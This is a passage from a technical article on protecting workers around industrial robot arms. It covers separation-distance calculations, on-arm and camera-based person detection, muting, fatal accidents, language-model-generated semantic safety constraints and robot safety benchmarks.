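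A sensor close to the arm may detect a reaching hand before it detects a walking body. Using a hand speed of 2 metres per second instead of the walking speed of 1.6 raises the person's share of the distance from 0.64 to 0.80 metres and the total to 1.35 metres. Pilz explains that designers may use the walking speed if the result at 2 metres per second exceeds half a metre, but the distance must then be at least half a metre. If ISO 10218-2 sets a different requirement for a robot, it takes precedence over ISO 13855.

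ISO describes its approach speeds as proven in practice, but the standard does not account for running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds the arm needs to react and stop, so a separation of 1.19 metres would not be enough. The integrator may have to add a barrier or move a walkway to prevent people from running towards the arm.

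The allowance for reaching can be much larger than in the example. A scanner near the floor detects a person's legs, but their hand may be 0.85 metres further forward. If it is, and position errors add 0.10 metres, the total becomes 1.84 metres. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the new edition includes a calculation of how far someone can reach over, through or under a detection zone when approaching it at right angles, and simpler fixed values for a parallel approach. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the sensor maker's manager for safety standards, says the edition also adds distances for measurement tolerances. An integrator who reuses an old margin in a new installation may therefore find it too small.

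### Sensors on the arm

Sensors mounted on the arm move with it, so they can measure the gap between a person and the arm more directly than a scanner on the floor. *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays* (Kumar, Arora and Sahin, 2019) tested three rings of eight time-of-flight sensors on a UR10 arm. The arm packed ten products into a box while a person walked along a set path through its working area. A motion capture system, which tracks a person's body precisely, provided the true distances. The 45 trials covered nine combinations of sensing method and speed rule.

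The typical error in the measured distance was 63 mm with the rings and 128 mm with a two-dimensional laser scanner. The scanner detected only the person's legs or lower torso and measured from the fixed base, so the researchers had to subtract the arm's 0.82-metre working radius from its readings. The robot also completed the task faster with the rings. But the rings were real sensors, while the scanner was simulated using recordings of the person's movements.

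Kumar and colleagues also compared ways of setting the robot's speed. Using only the arm's speed towards the person gave the highest productivity, but was less safe than including the person's speed as well.

One of the study's rules used fixed limits, slowing the arm to half speed at 1.1 metres and stopping it at 0.5 metres. With the study's figures for walking speed, reaction time and allowances, the formula for the protective separation distance requires about 0.95 metres at half speed, even if the arm stops in half the time it needs from full speed. The 0.5-metre limit is therefore too short, so the experiment is better evidence about which sensors measure distance well than about how productive a compliant installation would be.

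The rings also left gaps. Each sensor covers 25 degrees, so eight of them cover 200 of the 360 degrees around the arm. This leaves eight gaps of about 20 degrees, each roughly 35 centimetres wide at 1 metre away, wide enough for someone's arm to pass through undetected. The researchers later built a version with 16 sensors to deal with these gaps.

### Setting zones from records of where people stand

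The best size for a stop zone depends partly on where people walk. Bajrami and colleagues explain that a large zone lets the arm move fast but may extend into a walkway, so passers-by keep stopping it. A smaller zone causes fewer stops, but the arm has to move more slowly or brake harder. In the earlier example, slowing the arm from 1 to 0.9 metres per second shortens the separation distance by about 9 centimetres. This may be worthwhile if those 9 centimetres are part of a busy walkway, but if nobody ever stands there, it slows the work for no benefit.

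To find a good compromise, the researchers recorded people's positions around two working robot installations over several shifts. They then calculated how many stops each permitted zone would have caused and how much it would have slowed the robot. In one installation, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. If the zone is a circle around the arm, its area shrinks by about a third. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two installations.

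Records of where people usually stand can only help the integrator choose among zones that already meet the distance formula, because the records do not change how far an arm travels while it stops, and a rare visitor needs the same protection as a regular operator. The gain must come from fewer needless stops, a better choice of speed, or shrinking an original zone that was larger than necessary.

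The camera system used AI to find people and classify them as working at the robot or just passing. It had no connection to the safety functions, and the existing laser scanner continued to stop the arm, so a mistake by the camera system could not prevent a stop. A mistake could lead to a poor proposal, but a safety engineer reviewed the proposals.

The evidence comes from only two companies, and the researchers could not publish the full data because of confidentiality agreements. They describe the results as indicative. They found no other test customers, partly because of concerns about data protection. Both companies were reluctant to change an approved safety concept, since any change requires a new risk assessment. Collecting the data before the installation goes into service would avoid a later change, but the integrator would then have to predict how people will walk around the installation.

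### The Mantis MR-1

Some manufacturers build presence sensors into the arm. Mantis Robotics claimed in a February 2026 press release, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, that the MR-1 was the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with this certification. The arm reaches 900 mm, carries 5 kg and moves at up to 10 metres per second. According to the company, all the arm's safety features meet PL d, and it slows when its sensors detect moving objects within its range.

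Mantis names SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, as the certifier. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* also attributes this information to the company. Mantis's press release does not specify which editions of the standards apply, although ISO had replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 a year earlier.

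SGS publicises some of its work on robots. *Dobot CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218 Cybersecurity Compliance* (SGS, 2026), for example, covers another manufacturer's arms and cites the 2025 edition of the standard. Searches found no comparable SGS notice about the MR-1, but the arm may still be listed in the company's directory of certified products. Under its terms, a certificate that SGS issued for Fairino's arms is valid only while the products appear in that directory. A prospective buyer should therefore look for the MR-1 there and ask for its certificate, to see which sensors and safety functions are covered.

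The claim makes sense only if the arm slows down well before anyone gets near. Even if it could brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, it would need 0.2 seconds and 1 metre to stop from its top speed of 10 metres per second. A person walking towards it would cover another 0.32 metres in that time.

Mantis advertises the arm as using "Physical AI", but describes its safety sensing as range-based object detection. This suggests that the arm protects people by measuring distances, without needing to recognise them, though Mantis does not explain in its press release how the AI and the safety sensing are connected. The certification covers only the robot, so the integrator still has to apply Part 2 to the finished installation. Part 2 does not require a fence, and Machine Design notes that an integrator can use scanners and light curtains instead.

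### Needless stops and muting

The main drawback of treating every object as a person is lost time. If 30 people or trolleys an hour cross the edge of a stop zone and each stop takes 10 seconds, including the restart, the arm loses 5 minutes an hour. Needless stops also give workers a reason to defeat the sensor. A system that recognises people could avoid some of these stops, but the integrator would then depend on it not to miss anyone.

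The arm's own work can also trigger the sensors, such as when a learned controller swings a long workpiece through a light curtain. Sensors on the arm detect its other links and the table it works on. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by calculating the distance at which each sensor should detect the robot or a fixed object, and ignoring any reading close to that value. A hand lying flat on the table would give almost the same reading as the table, so their method might ignore it too.

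Muting automatically and temporarily suspends a protective device so that expected material can pass through. A common arrangement places extra sensors next to a light curtain where a conveyor enters the robot's working area. If they detect an object of the right length moving at the right speed, the safety controller ignores the curtain until the object has passed. The controller doesn't need to identify the object, because it uses only size and timing.

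While the curtain is muted, it does not protect people. A pallet 1.2 metres long that moves at 0.2 metres per second takes 6 seconds to pass a given point, and a person could walk 9.6 metres in that time. Integrators therefore make the opening only slightly larger than the pallet, so that nobody fits beside it, and end the muting as soon as the pallet is through, so that nobody can follow it in. Part 2 of ISO 10218 has a clause on muting and an annex of guidance on places where material enters and leaves.

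A learned controller should not be able to start muting on its own. If it wrongly predicts a delivery and switches off the light curtain, a fault in the untrusted software removes the protection meant to contain it. The muting signal should come from sensors and logic that meet the required performance level.

### Blind spots and people who stand still

A flat detection plane misses whatever is above or below it. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that its mobile robot cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets. The robot's only safety-rated sensors are laser scanners, which detect objects only in their plane. Around a fixed arm, a scanner near the floor may detect a worker's legs but not how far the worker is leaning over a table. In The Robot Report, Sandven of Sonair accepts that two-dimensional sensing is the current default for protecting people and does that job, but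 argues that it is not the best tool for a robot's full working space. Sonair sells a three-dimensional sensor, so it has an interest in this view, but the view is consistent with the limits of a flat detection plane.

Objects also cast shadows in which the sensor detects nothing. If a stack of boxes 1.2 metres wide stands 2 metres in front of a scanner, it hides a strip about 2.4 metres wide at a distance of 4 metres. If the boxes are inside the stop zone, the arm stops and anyone hidden behind them is safe. But if the integrator excludes the boxes from the zone so that the arm can keep working, someone could stand behind them and step out much closer to the arm than the calculation assumed. A second sensor on the other side can cover the shadow.

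Restarting can be dangerous for the same reason. After a worker walks through a light curtain and goes behind a machine, the curtain is clear, and an automatic restart could start the arm with the worker inside. ISO 13855 therefore requires additional measures wherever a whole person can fit inside the protected space. The integrator can install a sensor that monitors the entire space or place the reset button where nobody inside can reach it. MiR's mobile robot restarts automatically once its protective zone has been clear for 2 seconds, which is reasonable only if the sensors can detect anyone who is still in danger.

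Some sensors compare the current scene with a stored background and report only what has changed. This avoids stops for fixed machines and shelves, but someone has to record a new background when the layout changes. If a worker is standing still in the zone during the recording, the sensor stores them as part of the background. It may then fail to detect them while they stay there, and may report a change after they leave, although the zone is empty. A sensor that updates its background automatically can also store a motionless person as background, such as a technician kneeling in front of a machine. A new background should therefore take effect only after a person has confirmed that the zone is empty and tested the sensor with an object of known size.

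## Recognising people and adjusting the robot to them

Treating every object as a person causes needless stops. It also makes the arm keep the same distance from a hand as from a head, even where PFL would allow contact with a hand. An installation that has to keep working beside moving equipment needs a system that recognises people, and one that has to let hands come closer than heads needs a system that also recognises body parts.

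It is less clear that a robot needs AI perception to steer round a person instead of stopping. FANUC's *AI Robots that Avoid People* describes a robot that uses cameras to recognise a human arm in its path, changes its path without stopping work, and returns to the original path when the way is clear. But a robot could also steer round anything that a distance sensor detects. It needs recognition only if it has to avoid the person while approaching something else nearby, such as the part it is supposed to pick up. FANUC gives no detection rate or minimum distance, so readers cannot judge from the description how well the system protects people.

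### From image to movement

*Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues and hosted by the University of York, gives a worked design for a system that recognises people. A camera mounted above an arm sends images to Mask R-CNN, a neural network that gives each object it finds an outline, a rectangle, a class and a confidence score. The classes are the operator and the robot, including the robot's separate parts. Software converts the rectangles' corners into floor positions and checks whether the operator's rectangle overlaps the robot's. Depending on the result, the system slows the robot or warns the operator.

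Detection depends on the training images. Wang and colleagues used up to 2,000 photographs of people from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Few such photographs are taken from directly overhead, where mostly a worker's head and shoulders are visible. A simulator produced many more pictures of robots, so the network had far fewer examples of people to learn from. In the guide's examples, the network finds the operator with high confidence, but the guide doesn't report how often it misses one. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) instead retrained existing detectors on labelled recordings from the crane's workspace.

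The guide suggests discarding any result with a confidence score below a threshold such as 80%. If a worker crouches and the score drops to 75%, the system treats that spot as empty. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) tested a different network on a scene with nobody in it and chose a threshold of 60%, because detections below that were often false alarms. This test does not measure how many real people would score below 60%.

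A laser scanner does the opposite by default, stopping the arm for any unexpected surface in its zone. An integrator could make a camera system do the same by training the network to recognise trolleys and stopping the arm for everything else. Missing a trolley would then only cause an unnecessary stop, but a person mistaken for a trolley would still be in danger.

Wang and colleagues point out that a network that misses someone in one image may detect them in a later one. At 30 images a second, one miss delays detection by 33 milliseconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second get about 9 centimetres closer together. But successive images are nearly identical, so a posture or shadow that causes one miss can easily cause ten in a row, by which time the person and the arm would be 87 centimetres closer.

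To locate the operator, the software must know where the camera is relative to the robot's base. Wang and colleagues repeated this calibration five times and calculated a typical error of 5 centimetres. They suggest enlarging the rectangles by one, two or three times that amount, for a confidence of 68%, 95% or 99.7%. Five calibrations are weak evidence for a figure as high as 99.7%. The enlargement also does not account for a rectangle that cuts off an outstretched hand, or a camera that someone has knocked since the calibration.

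The York example ignores height, so an arm passing well above a kneeling worker counts as overlapping the worker. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the image, can supply the third dimension but adds errors. Bajrami and colleagues replaced invalid depth readings, which occur at edges and on reflective surfaces, with a valid reading from a nearby pixel. At the edge of a hand, that reading might come from a wall a metre behind the hand.

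Depth readings are also unreliable for joints that the person's own body hides from the camera. *Seeing Through Occlusion* (2026) describes a correction that uses Pythagoras' theorem and the fixed length of a person's arm. Suppose an upper arm is 30 centimetres long, and the shoulder and elbow are 18 centimetres apart across the camera's view. The elbow must then be 24 centimetres (√(30² − 18²)) nearer to the camera than the shoulder or further away. The arm's length alone does not determine which, and the wrong choice would misplace the elbow by 48 centimetres.

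Next, a tracker links the detections in successive images to calculate each person's speed and direction. It may confuse two people who cross paths, and position errors also cause speed errors. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025), which used a depth camera and a common detection network, reports a speed error of 16.6% when a working mobile robot made the measurement and 9.61% when a second robot observed from a better position. Sometimes the system measured movement while the person stood still, which would only slow the arm. Missing a person's movement is dangerous if the measured speed replaces the assumed 1.6 metres per second in the distance formula.

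The system then has to decide whether the person is too close. In the York example, it treats the robot as safe while the rectangles do not overlap and as dangerous once they overlap by more than 10 pixels. Wang and colleagues call this rather conservative, and it can be, because a rectangle around an arm that points diagonally across the image contains a lot of empty floor. But if the arm points straight along one side of the image, its rectangle ends at the tool, and someone walking towards the tool triggers no reaction until they have almost reached it. The example arm from the previous section needs 1.19 metres of separation at that moment, so an integrator would have to enlarge the rectangles by the protective separation distance.

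Finally, the software has to change the arm's speed or path. If the computer freezes after reporting that the area is clear, the arm may keep moving. A safety controller can guard against this by requiring a new message at fixed intervals and stopping the arm if none arrives. The controller can't detect the error if the network sends its messages on time but wrongly reports that the floor is empty. Wang and colleagues warn that their approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

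### Different distances for hands and heads

Many experiments replace the rectangle with body points. A network estimates where the nose, shoulders, elbows and wrists are in the image, and a depth camera measures how far away they are. The software can then apply a separate limit to each combination of body point and robot part.

In *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction*, Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann (2018) tested different stopping distances for different parts of a person's body, using Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot stopped if its hand came within 0.26 metres of the person's wrist or 0.36 metres of their nose. The researchers added 0.10 metres to both distances to simulate a sharp tool in the robot's hand. They could choose the basic distance arbitrarily because the robot was too small and weak to be dangerous.

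Each limit includes an allowance for the flesh around the body point. The allowance for the wrist was 15 centimetres, but an adult's hand often measures 18 to 20 centimetres from wrist to fingertip, so the allowance does not cover outstretched fingers or a screwdriver held in the hand.

The 2019 experiment by Svarny and colleagues used an industrial arm, the KUKA LBR iiwa, and combined SSM with PFL. The arm repeatedly moved objects while an operator reached in to replace one of them. At its full speed of 1 metre per second, the arm needed a separation of 1.17 metres, of which the person's walking accounted for 0.85. The contact formula allowed 0.50 metres per second for a blow to the chest, so the researchers set a reduced speed of 0.42 at which contact would be acceptable. They ruled out any contact with the head. They compared five rules, shown here without the allowances for body size:

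| Distance measured | Slows at (m) | Stops at (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's base to any body point | – | 1.97 |
| Robot's base to any body point | 2.13 | 1.40 |
| Any moving part of the arm to any body point | – | 1.17 |
| Any moving part of the arm to any body point | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Any moving part of the arm to any body point, but stopping only for the head | 1.33 | 0.60 |

The arm performed the task 20 times under each rule. It was fastest under the last rule and second fastest under the one before it. Only the last rule requires recognition. Sensors on the arm could measure the distances needed for the two rules before it without identifying anything.

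The distances were also shorter than a factory would need. The reaction time of 0.1 seconds covered the robot's response to a stop signal, but not the time the camera and the network took to produce that signal, and the calculation included no separate allowance for errors in the camera's measurements. A speed of 0.42 metres per second may be acceptable for a chest that can recoil, but the same formula allows only about 0.15 metres per second for a hand trapped against a table by an arm of this mass. A rule that lets hands come close to a moving arm would have to keep the arm within that lower limit wherever it could trap a hand.

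In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), Thumm, Frei and colleagues use data to calculate the allowance for error. Their system finds body points in images from two cameras, predicts where each point will be until the arm can stop, and surrounds each prediction with a sphere. The arm may make a movement only if it will stay clear of all the spheres until it has stopped.

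The researchers choose the size of the spheres by comparing predictions with recorded movements. They divide each error by the uncertainty the network predicted for it, then find the ratio that only a small, chosen share of the recordings exceed. The sphere's radius is that ratio multiplied by the predicted uncertainty, so a ratio of 4 and an uncertainty of 2 centimetres give a radius of 8 centimetres. The resulting volumes were 7.6 times smaller than those based on worst-case human movement, which for a sphere means about half the radius.

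The method only works for people who move much like those in the recordings. A monitor therefore checks for unfamiliar images and movements, and when it finds any, the system can continue with an earlier prediction. This reduced interruptions by 24% in tests on a real robot, but a prediction made before someone trips cannot account for the fall. Thumm and colleagues also assume that exactly one person is present throughout. They defer the case of people entering or leaving the workspace to future work, though in a factory the moment when someone walks in is often the most important.

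According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, robots that continuously measure a person's pose can keep working with the person only about 0.2 metres away. But if something blocks the camera's view at that distance, the robot has little room to stop.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) tested an arm that moves away from a tracked hand instead of stopping. Its software calculates the force that imaginary springs and dampers would exert between the hand and the arm, so a faster approach pushes the arm away harder. This force does not guarantee any particular distance, so the researchers measured how long the arm was closer than the protective separation distance.

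They calculated that distance assuming a human speed of only 0.8 metres per second. If the arm brakes evenly from 0.3 metres per second, their figures give about 0.35 metres. With the usual human speed of 1.6 metres per second, the distance would be 0.53 metres.

### Hidden, crouching and reflective workers

A robot arm can block an overhead camera's view of a hand just when the arm is above it. Suppose the camera is 2.1 metres above a table, and an arm 15 centimetres wide passes 1.5 metres below the camera. The arm hides a strip of the table 21 centimetres wide, enough to cover a hand.

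More cameras help, but many may be needed. *OmniRobotHome* (2026) studied how many it takes to see each of a person's joints from at least two directions. Under ideal conditions, fewer than 10 cameras covered nearly all joints, but a furnished room needed 19 to reach 95%. Even with 38 cameras, feet and legs had the poorest coverage.

Published studies from 2025 and 2026 do not give a single miss rate for workers near robot arms, because each measured something different. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested a system that infers what a worker is about to do. The system scored 77% with the face hidden and 43% with the upper body hidden. With the whole body hidden, almost no usable features remained. A system could fail to infer a worker's intention and still detect the worker, so these figures overstate how much hiding the body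 would impair plain person detection.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) directly measured how often detectors miss people, but in street scenes. Hiding any joint significantly increased the share of pedestrians they missed, and hiding the lower body increased it most. On a street, a parked car typically hides the lower body, and a workbench or loaded pallet would hide the same part of a factory worker.

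*Chemist Eye* (2025) used a model that processes images and text to monitor people in a laboratory with mobile robots. The model distinguished standing people from those lying, sitting or crawling with 97% accuracy. This is useful for calling help after an accident, but a 3% error rate would be far too high if each answer decided whether an arm should stop.

Protective clothing can make a worker harder to locate. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) tested a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in three dimensions, on someone in a high-visibility vest. The reflective strips appeared very bright, but the lidar often returned no distance readings for them, so the software had to use points on the surrounding fabric. That worked for a vest, but a narrow reflective band on a moving wrist might leave the software few points to use.

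One factory deployment avoided much of this difficulty because its neural network did not need to distinguish a crouching worker from a trolley. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the network estimated how much of two zones around a workstation was occupied. The robot stopped if more than 0.1% of the inner zone was occupied, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone exceeded that threshold.

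This system uses AI for presence detection, but certified laser scanners already do a similar job. The researchers describe it as a prototype rather than a certified safety system. Its outer zone extended only 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, a distance that a person walks in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

### The price of delay

Every stage between the image and the command takes time. In the formula for the protective separation distance, the reaction time multiplies both the person's speed v_h and the robot's speed v_r. An extra delay Δt therefore adds

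ΔS = (v_h + v_r)Δt

With v_h = 1.6 and v_r = 1 metre per second, this gives the 0.26 metres per 100 milliseconds found earlier. The delays below are illustrative, for a camera that takes 30 images a second:

| Cause of delay | Milliseconds | Extra distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | 33 | 0.09 |
| Running the neural network | 50 | 0.13 |
| Confirming the detection in two more images | 67 | 0.17 |
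| Total | 150 | 0.39 |

If these delays are added to the 0.1 seconds assumed earlier, the required distance rises from 1.19 to 1.58 metres. Confirming each detection reduces false alarms, but it adds more to the required distance than running the network does. If an installation lacks the extra space, the arm has to move more slowly. With 100 milliseconds of additional delay, the example arm could approach a person 1.19 metres away at only about 0.72 metres per second instead of 1.

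A camera may still save space overall. A floor-level scanner may need 0.85 metres to allow for a reaching hand. If a camera could reliably locate the hand, most of that distance would be unnecessary, which could more than offset the 0.39 metres lost to delay. But there is no saving if the arm blocks the camera's view of the hand.

In January 2026, Algorized (2026) announced a system with KUKA that uses radar instead of cameras. The company says its software distinguishes people from robots and other equipment, predicts what the people are about to do, and adjusts the arm's speed without stopping it. It also advertises "zero latency", which cannot be literally true because measuring a movement takes time.

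Algorized says the system can detect a motionless person by their breathing and heartbeat, which would address a known weakness of radar. Detecting breathing could reveal someone inside the workspace before a restart, but it would be too slow to stop an arm for a person who has just walked in, because an adult at rest takes a breath only every three to five seconds. The announcement claims SIL 2 certification, roughly comparable to PL d, for the Texas Instruments radar sensor but not for the software that distinguishes people from objects.

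### The South Korean death in 2023

Several news reports presented a death in Goseong, South Korea, as a robot's failure to recognise a person. On 7 November 2023, a robotics company employee in his forties was checking the sensors of a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited a Yonhap news agency report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box* attributed this explanation to the police.

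Within two days of the accident, the police were giving a different account. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quotes an investigator who said that the robot did not use advanced AI and simply moved boxes. Another officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". He said security video indicated that the man had approached the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it.

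The police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, but this was early evidence, and searches found no later official conclusion. *インシデント 599*, the Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's Incident 599, still describes the robot as reportedly unable to tell the man from a box.

If the later police account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, so better box recognition would not have saved the man. A system that also recognised people might have saved him if it could detect him when he was partly hidden by the box he was carrying, and could stop the arm. But he was there because someone wanted the sensors checked, and a recognition system that relied on them might also have failed.

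A separate scanner around the robot could have stopped it whether or not he was holding a box. But the scanner would have helped only if it was active during the inspection, and a technician who wants to see how the robot responds to a box has a reason to suspend it. When the scanner is suspended, the robot should run in manual reduced-speed mode and move only while the technician holds down an enabling switch.

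Isolating the robot during maintenance would have been the most reliable protection. To isolate a machine, a technician cuts its power and locks the switch off, so that neither a colleague nor a sensor signal can start it. Testing a robot may require power, but a technician can check whether a sensor detects a box while the motors stay locked off. Only the final test of the arm's response needs the motors, and the technician can watch that from outside the robot's reach.

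Other accidents support the same conclusion. Asia Business Daily reports that a woman in South Korea died after a colleague accidentally started the robot she was cleaning. In Queensland, a robot arm reactivated in January 2025, knocked a worker over and broke three of their ribs. The state's workplace safety prosecutor, OWHSP (2026), reports that the company had no isolation procedure and no safeguards to make the arm safe before workers entered. A magistrate fined the company 125,000 Australian dollars.

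OSHA investigated a similar case at a car parts factory in Alabama, where four employees entered a robot cell in 2016 to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and killed a 20-year-old machine operator. A scanner covering the whole cell could have blocked the restart without recognising anyone, and a lock on the power supply would have prevented it without a sensor.

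## Rules that depend on what objects are and what people are doing

A robot that detects a person and measures the distance correctly can still be dangerous because of what it is carrying or what the person is doing. Semantic rules cover these hazards. In a factory, they might forbid the arm from swinging a blade or a hot part past a person, require it to hand over tools handle-first, or forbid it from starting while someone is reaching in to clear a jam.

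### Why coordinates are not enough

In a workplace that never changes, coordinates can replace many semantic rules. If the arm always takes the same knife from the same rack and workers always stay behind a painted line, a keep-out zone in front of the line keeps the blade away from them.

A learned controller may pick up whatever is in front of it, and workers move around. A fixed list of coordinates cannot define the forbidden region, because the region moves with the worker and exists only while the gripper holds something dangerous. A point above a bench may be safe for a sponge, forbidden for a blade while someone leans there, and safe again a second later.

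An engineer can write the rule relative to objects instead, for example by keeping any blade at least 0.5 metres from any person. A conventional program can easily check that distance once something has identified the blade and the person. A rule that tools must be handed over handle first also depends on identification. If the unit vector u points from the blade to the handle and the unit vector n points from the tool to the worker's hand, the handle is within 20 degrees of the right direction when u · n is at least 0.94. The encoders give the gripper's orientation, but they don't indicate which end of the tool is the handle.

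The rule about jams needs less recognition. A light curtain across the opening can detect a hand, and the safety controller can then block a start. Recognition becomes necessary if parts also pass through the opening and the arm has to keep working around them.

Writing every rule by hand would also take too long. With 30 objects to carry, 40 kinds of object nearby and 12 spatial relationships, such as "above" and "around", someone would have to consider 14,400 combinations.

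### From a language model's answer to a constraint

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, automated this work with a language model, a neural network trained on text. The result, which they call a semantic safety filter, is a supervising function like those described earlier, except that AI supplies some of its constraints.

The system first builds a three-dimensional map from about 50 to 200 images taken with a depth camera. Software divides the scene into objects and gives each one a label and a cloud of points that marks its surface. The system then asks the language model GPT-4o about each nearby object in combination with the object in the gripper. It asks about each spatial relationship several times and takes the majority answer. For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers become these constraints:

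| Question | Answer | Constraint on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the cup not go? | Above the laptop | A forbidden region over the laptop |
| Does the arm need extra caution near the laptop? | Yes | A slower approach to the region |
| May the cup rotate freely? | No | A penalty for turning the gripper |

To build the forbidden region, the software fits a smooth shape around the laptop's points. In its simplest form, the shape is an ellipsoid with half-widths a, b and c. For a gripper at x, y and z relative to the centre,

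h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

The gripper is outside the region when h is positive. If a is 0.25 metres, a gripper 0.30 metres from the centre along the x axis has h = 0.44 and is permitted. At 0.20 metres, h is −0.36 and the gripper is inside the region. For the relationship "above", the software copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits the shape around both sets, which produces a tall column.

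The filter then applies a barrier function to h. In one demonstration, the normal rule was ḣ ≥ −h² and the cautious rule was ḣ ≥ −h²/4. An arm moving at the cautious limit takes four times as long to close the same gap. The filter recalculates the joint speeds 45 times a second.

In two tests on a real Franka arm that a person steered remotely, the semantic filter reduced constraint violations to zero. When the arm carried a cup of water near books, it violated constraints in 70% of time steps without a filter and 65% with a filter that only prevented collisions. When it carried a knife near balloons and a paper towel, the figures were 49% and 31%.

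They also used the filter with learned controllers in a kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter did not slow people down in a separate bottle-carrying task, where they completed 132 runs an hour with it and 120 without it.

### What the AI judges and what the filter guarantees

The zero violations show only that the arm stayed within the constraints the system had generated. Those constraints could still be wrong if the map, the labels or the language model were wrong.

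Brunke and colleagues checked the language model separately on a set of more than 50 constraints. It found 99% of the needed constraints, but only 60% of those it produced were correct. At these rates, a workplace that needs 100 constraints would get 99 of them plus 66 unnecessary ones. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until accuracy on their validation data was high enough, so the model may do worse on new scenes.

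As with other barrier functions, the filter's guarantee depends on the joints following their commanded speeds. The gripper must also start outside the forbidden region. The researchers tested scenes that were static apart from the object the arm was moving. If a worker slides a laptop under the cup after the system has built its map, the filter has no constraint for the laptop.

The region restricts the position of the end effector, so an integrator would have to enlarge it for a long blade. The rotation rule is weaker still. The filter penalizes turning the gripper but does not forbid it, because a strict rule could leave the arm with no permitted movement. With the cup, the penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%.

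This rule also keeps the object in the orientation it had when the arm picked it up. That suits a full cup, but if the arm picked up a screwdriver with the blade towards the worker, it would keep it that way. To offer the handle first, the rule would need a target direction that follows the worker's hand.

Rules about the order of events need a different kind of constraint. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes Safety Chip, which translates written rules into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold or must happen before something else. Safety Chip then blocks planned actions that would break those rules. A rule for clearing jams might forbid any start after a guard opens until someone presses a reset button. Two switches can detect those events without AI. But enforcing a rule about a hand among moving parts requires a system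 that recognises the hand.

Some hazards, such as knocking over a stack by pushing something else against it, are hard to describe as a shape or a sequence. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a neural network that receives the camera images, the written rule and a proposed movement, and estimates whether the movement will lead to a violation. If the estimate isn't safe enough, the filter looks for a similar movement with a better one. This covers more kinds of rule but loses the separation in Brunke and colleagues' design, because the filter uses a learned estimate to determine both what is dangerous and whether a movement avoids it.

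### Tests of semantic safety

Google DeepMind publishes a series of tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions produced from real scenes and hospital injury reports. A model's score is the share of cases in which its answer about safety matches human judgement. Sermanet and colleagues also tested "constitutions", written safety rules placed in the model's prompt. Agreement rose from 68.7% to 80.6% when software automatically amended one of these constitutions. The highest rate in the paper was 84.3%.

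Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0. They used Google's models to turn injury reports into written scenarios and short videos, and to produce images that tested a robot's physical limits. People supplied the correct answers, and the researchers removed items on which they disagreed too much. The main results were these:

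| Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| The same scenarios | Judge whether an action is safe | 74% correct for the best models |
| 287 videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 images, each with a rule | Point to objects that satisfy the rule | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

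One image rule limited each of the robot's arms to 10 kg, required both arms for heavier objects, and prohibited lifting anything over 20 kg. The model had to estimate weights from the picture. An answer counted as a violation if any point fell on a forbidden object, so a model that pointed at nothing would have had no violations. The researchers therefore also checked pointing accuracy when they trained a model on 200 further examples. That model had the lowest violation rate, and its accuracy did not change significantly.

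The ASIMOV-2.0 results date from September 2025, and newer models score much higher on related tests. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells customer-support AI, lists these scores from Google's own tests:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
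|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

All four models detected nearby people too poorly for use in a safety function. Utomo also reports that the model's streaming interface accepts at most one image a second. A person can walk 1.6 metres between images, which is further than the test distance.

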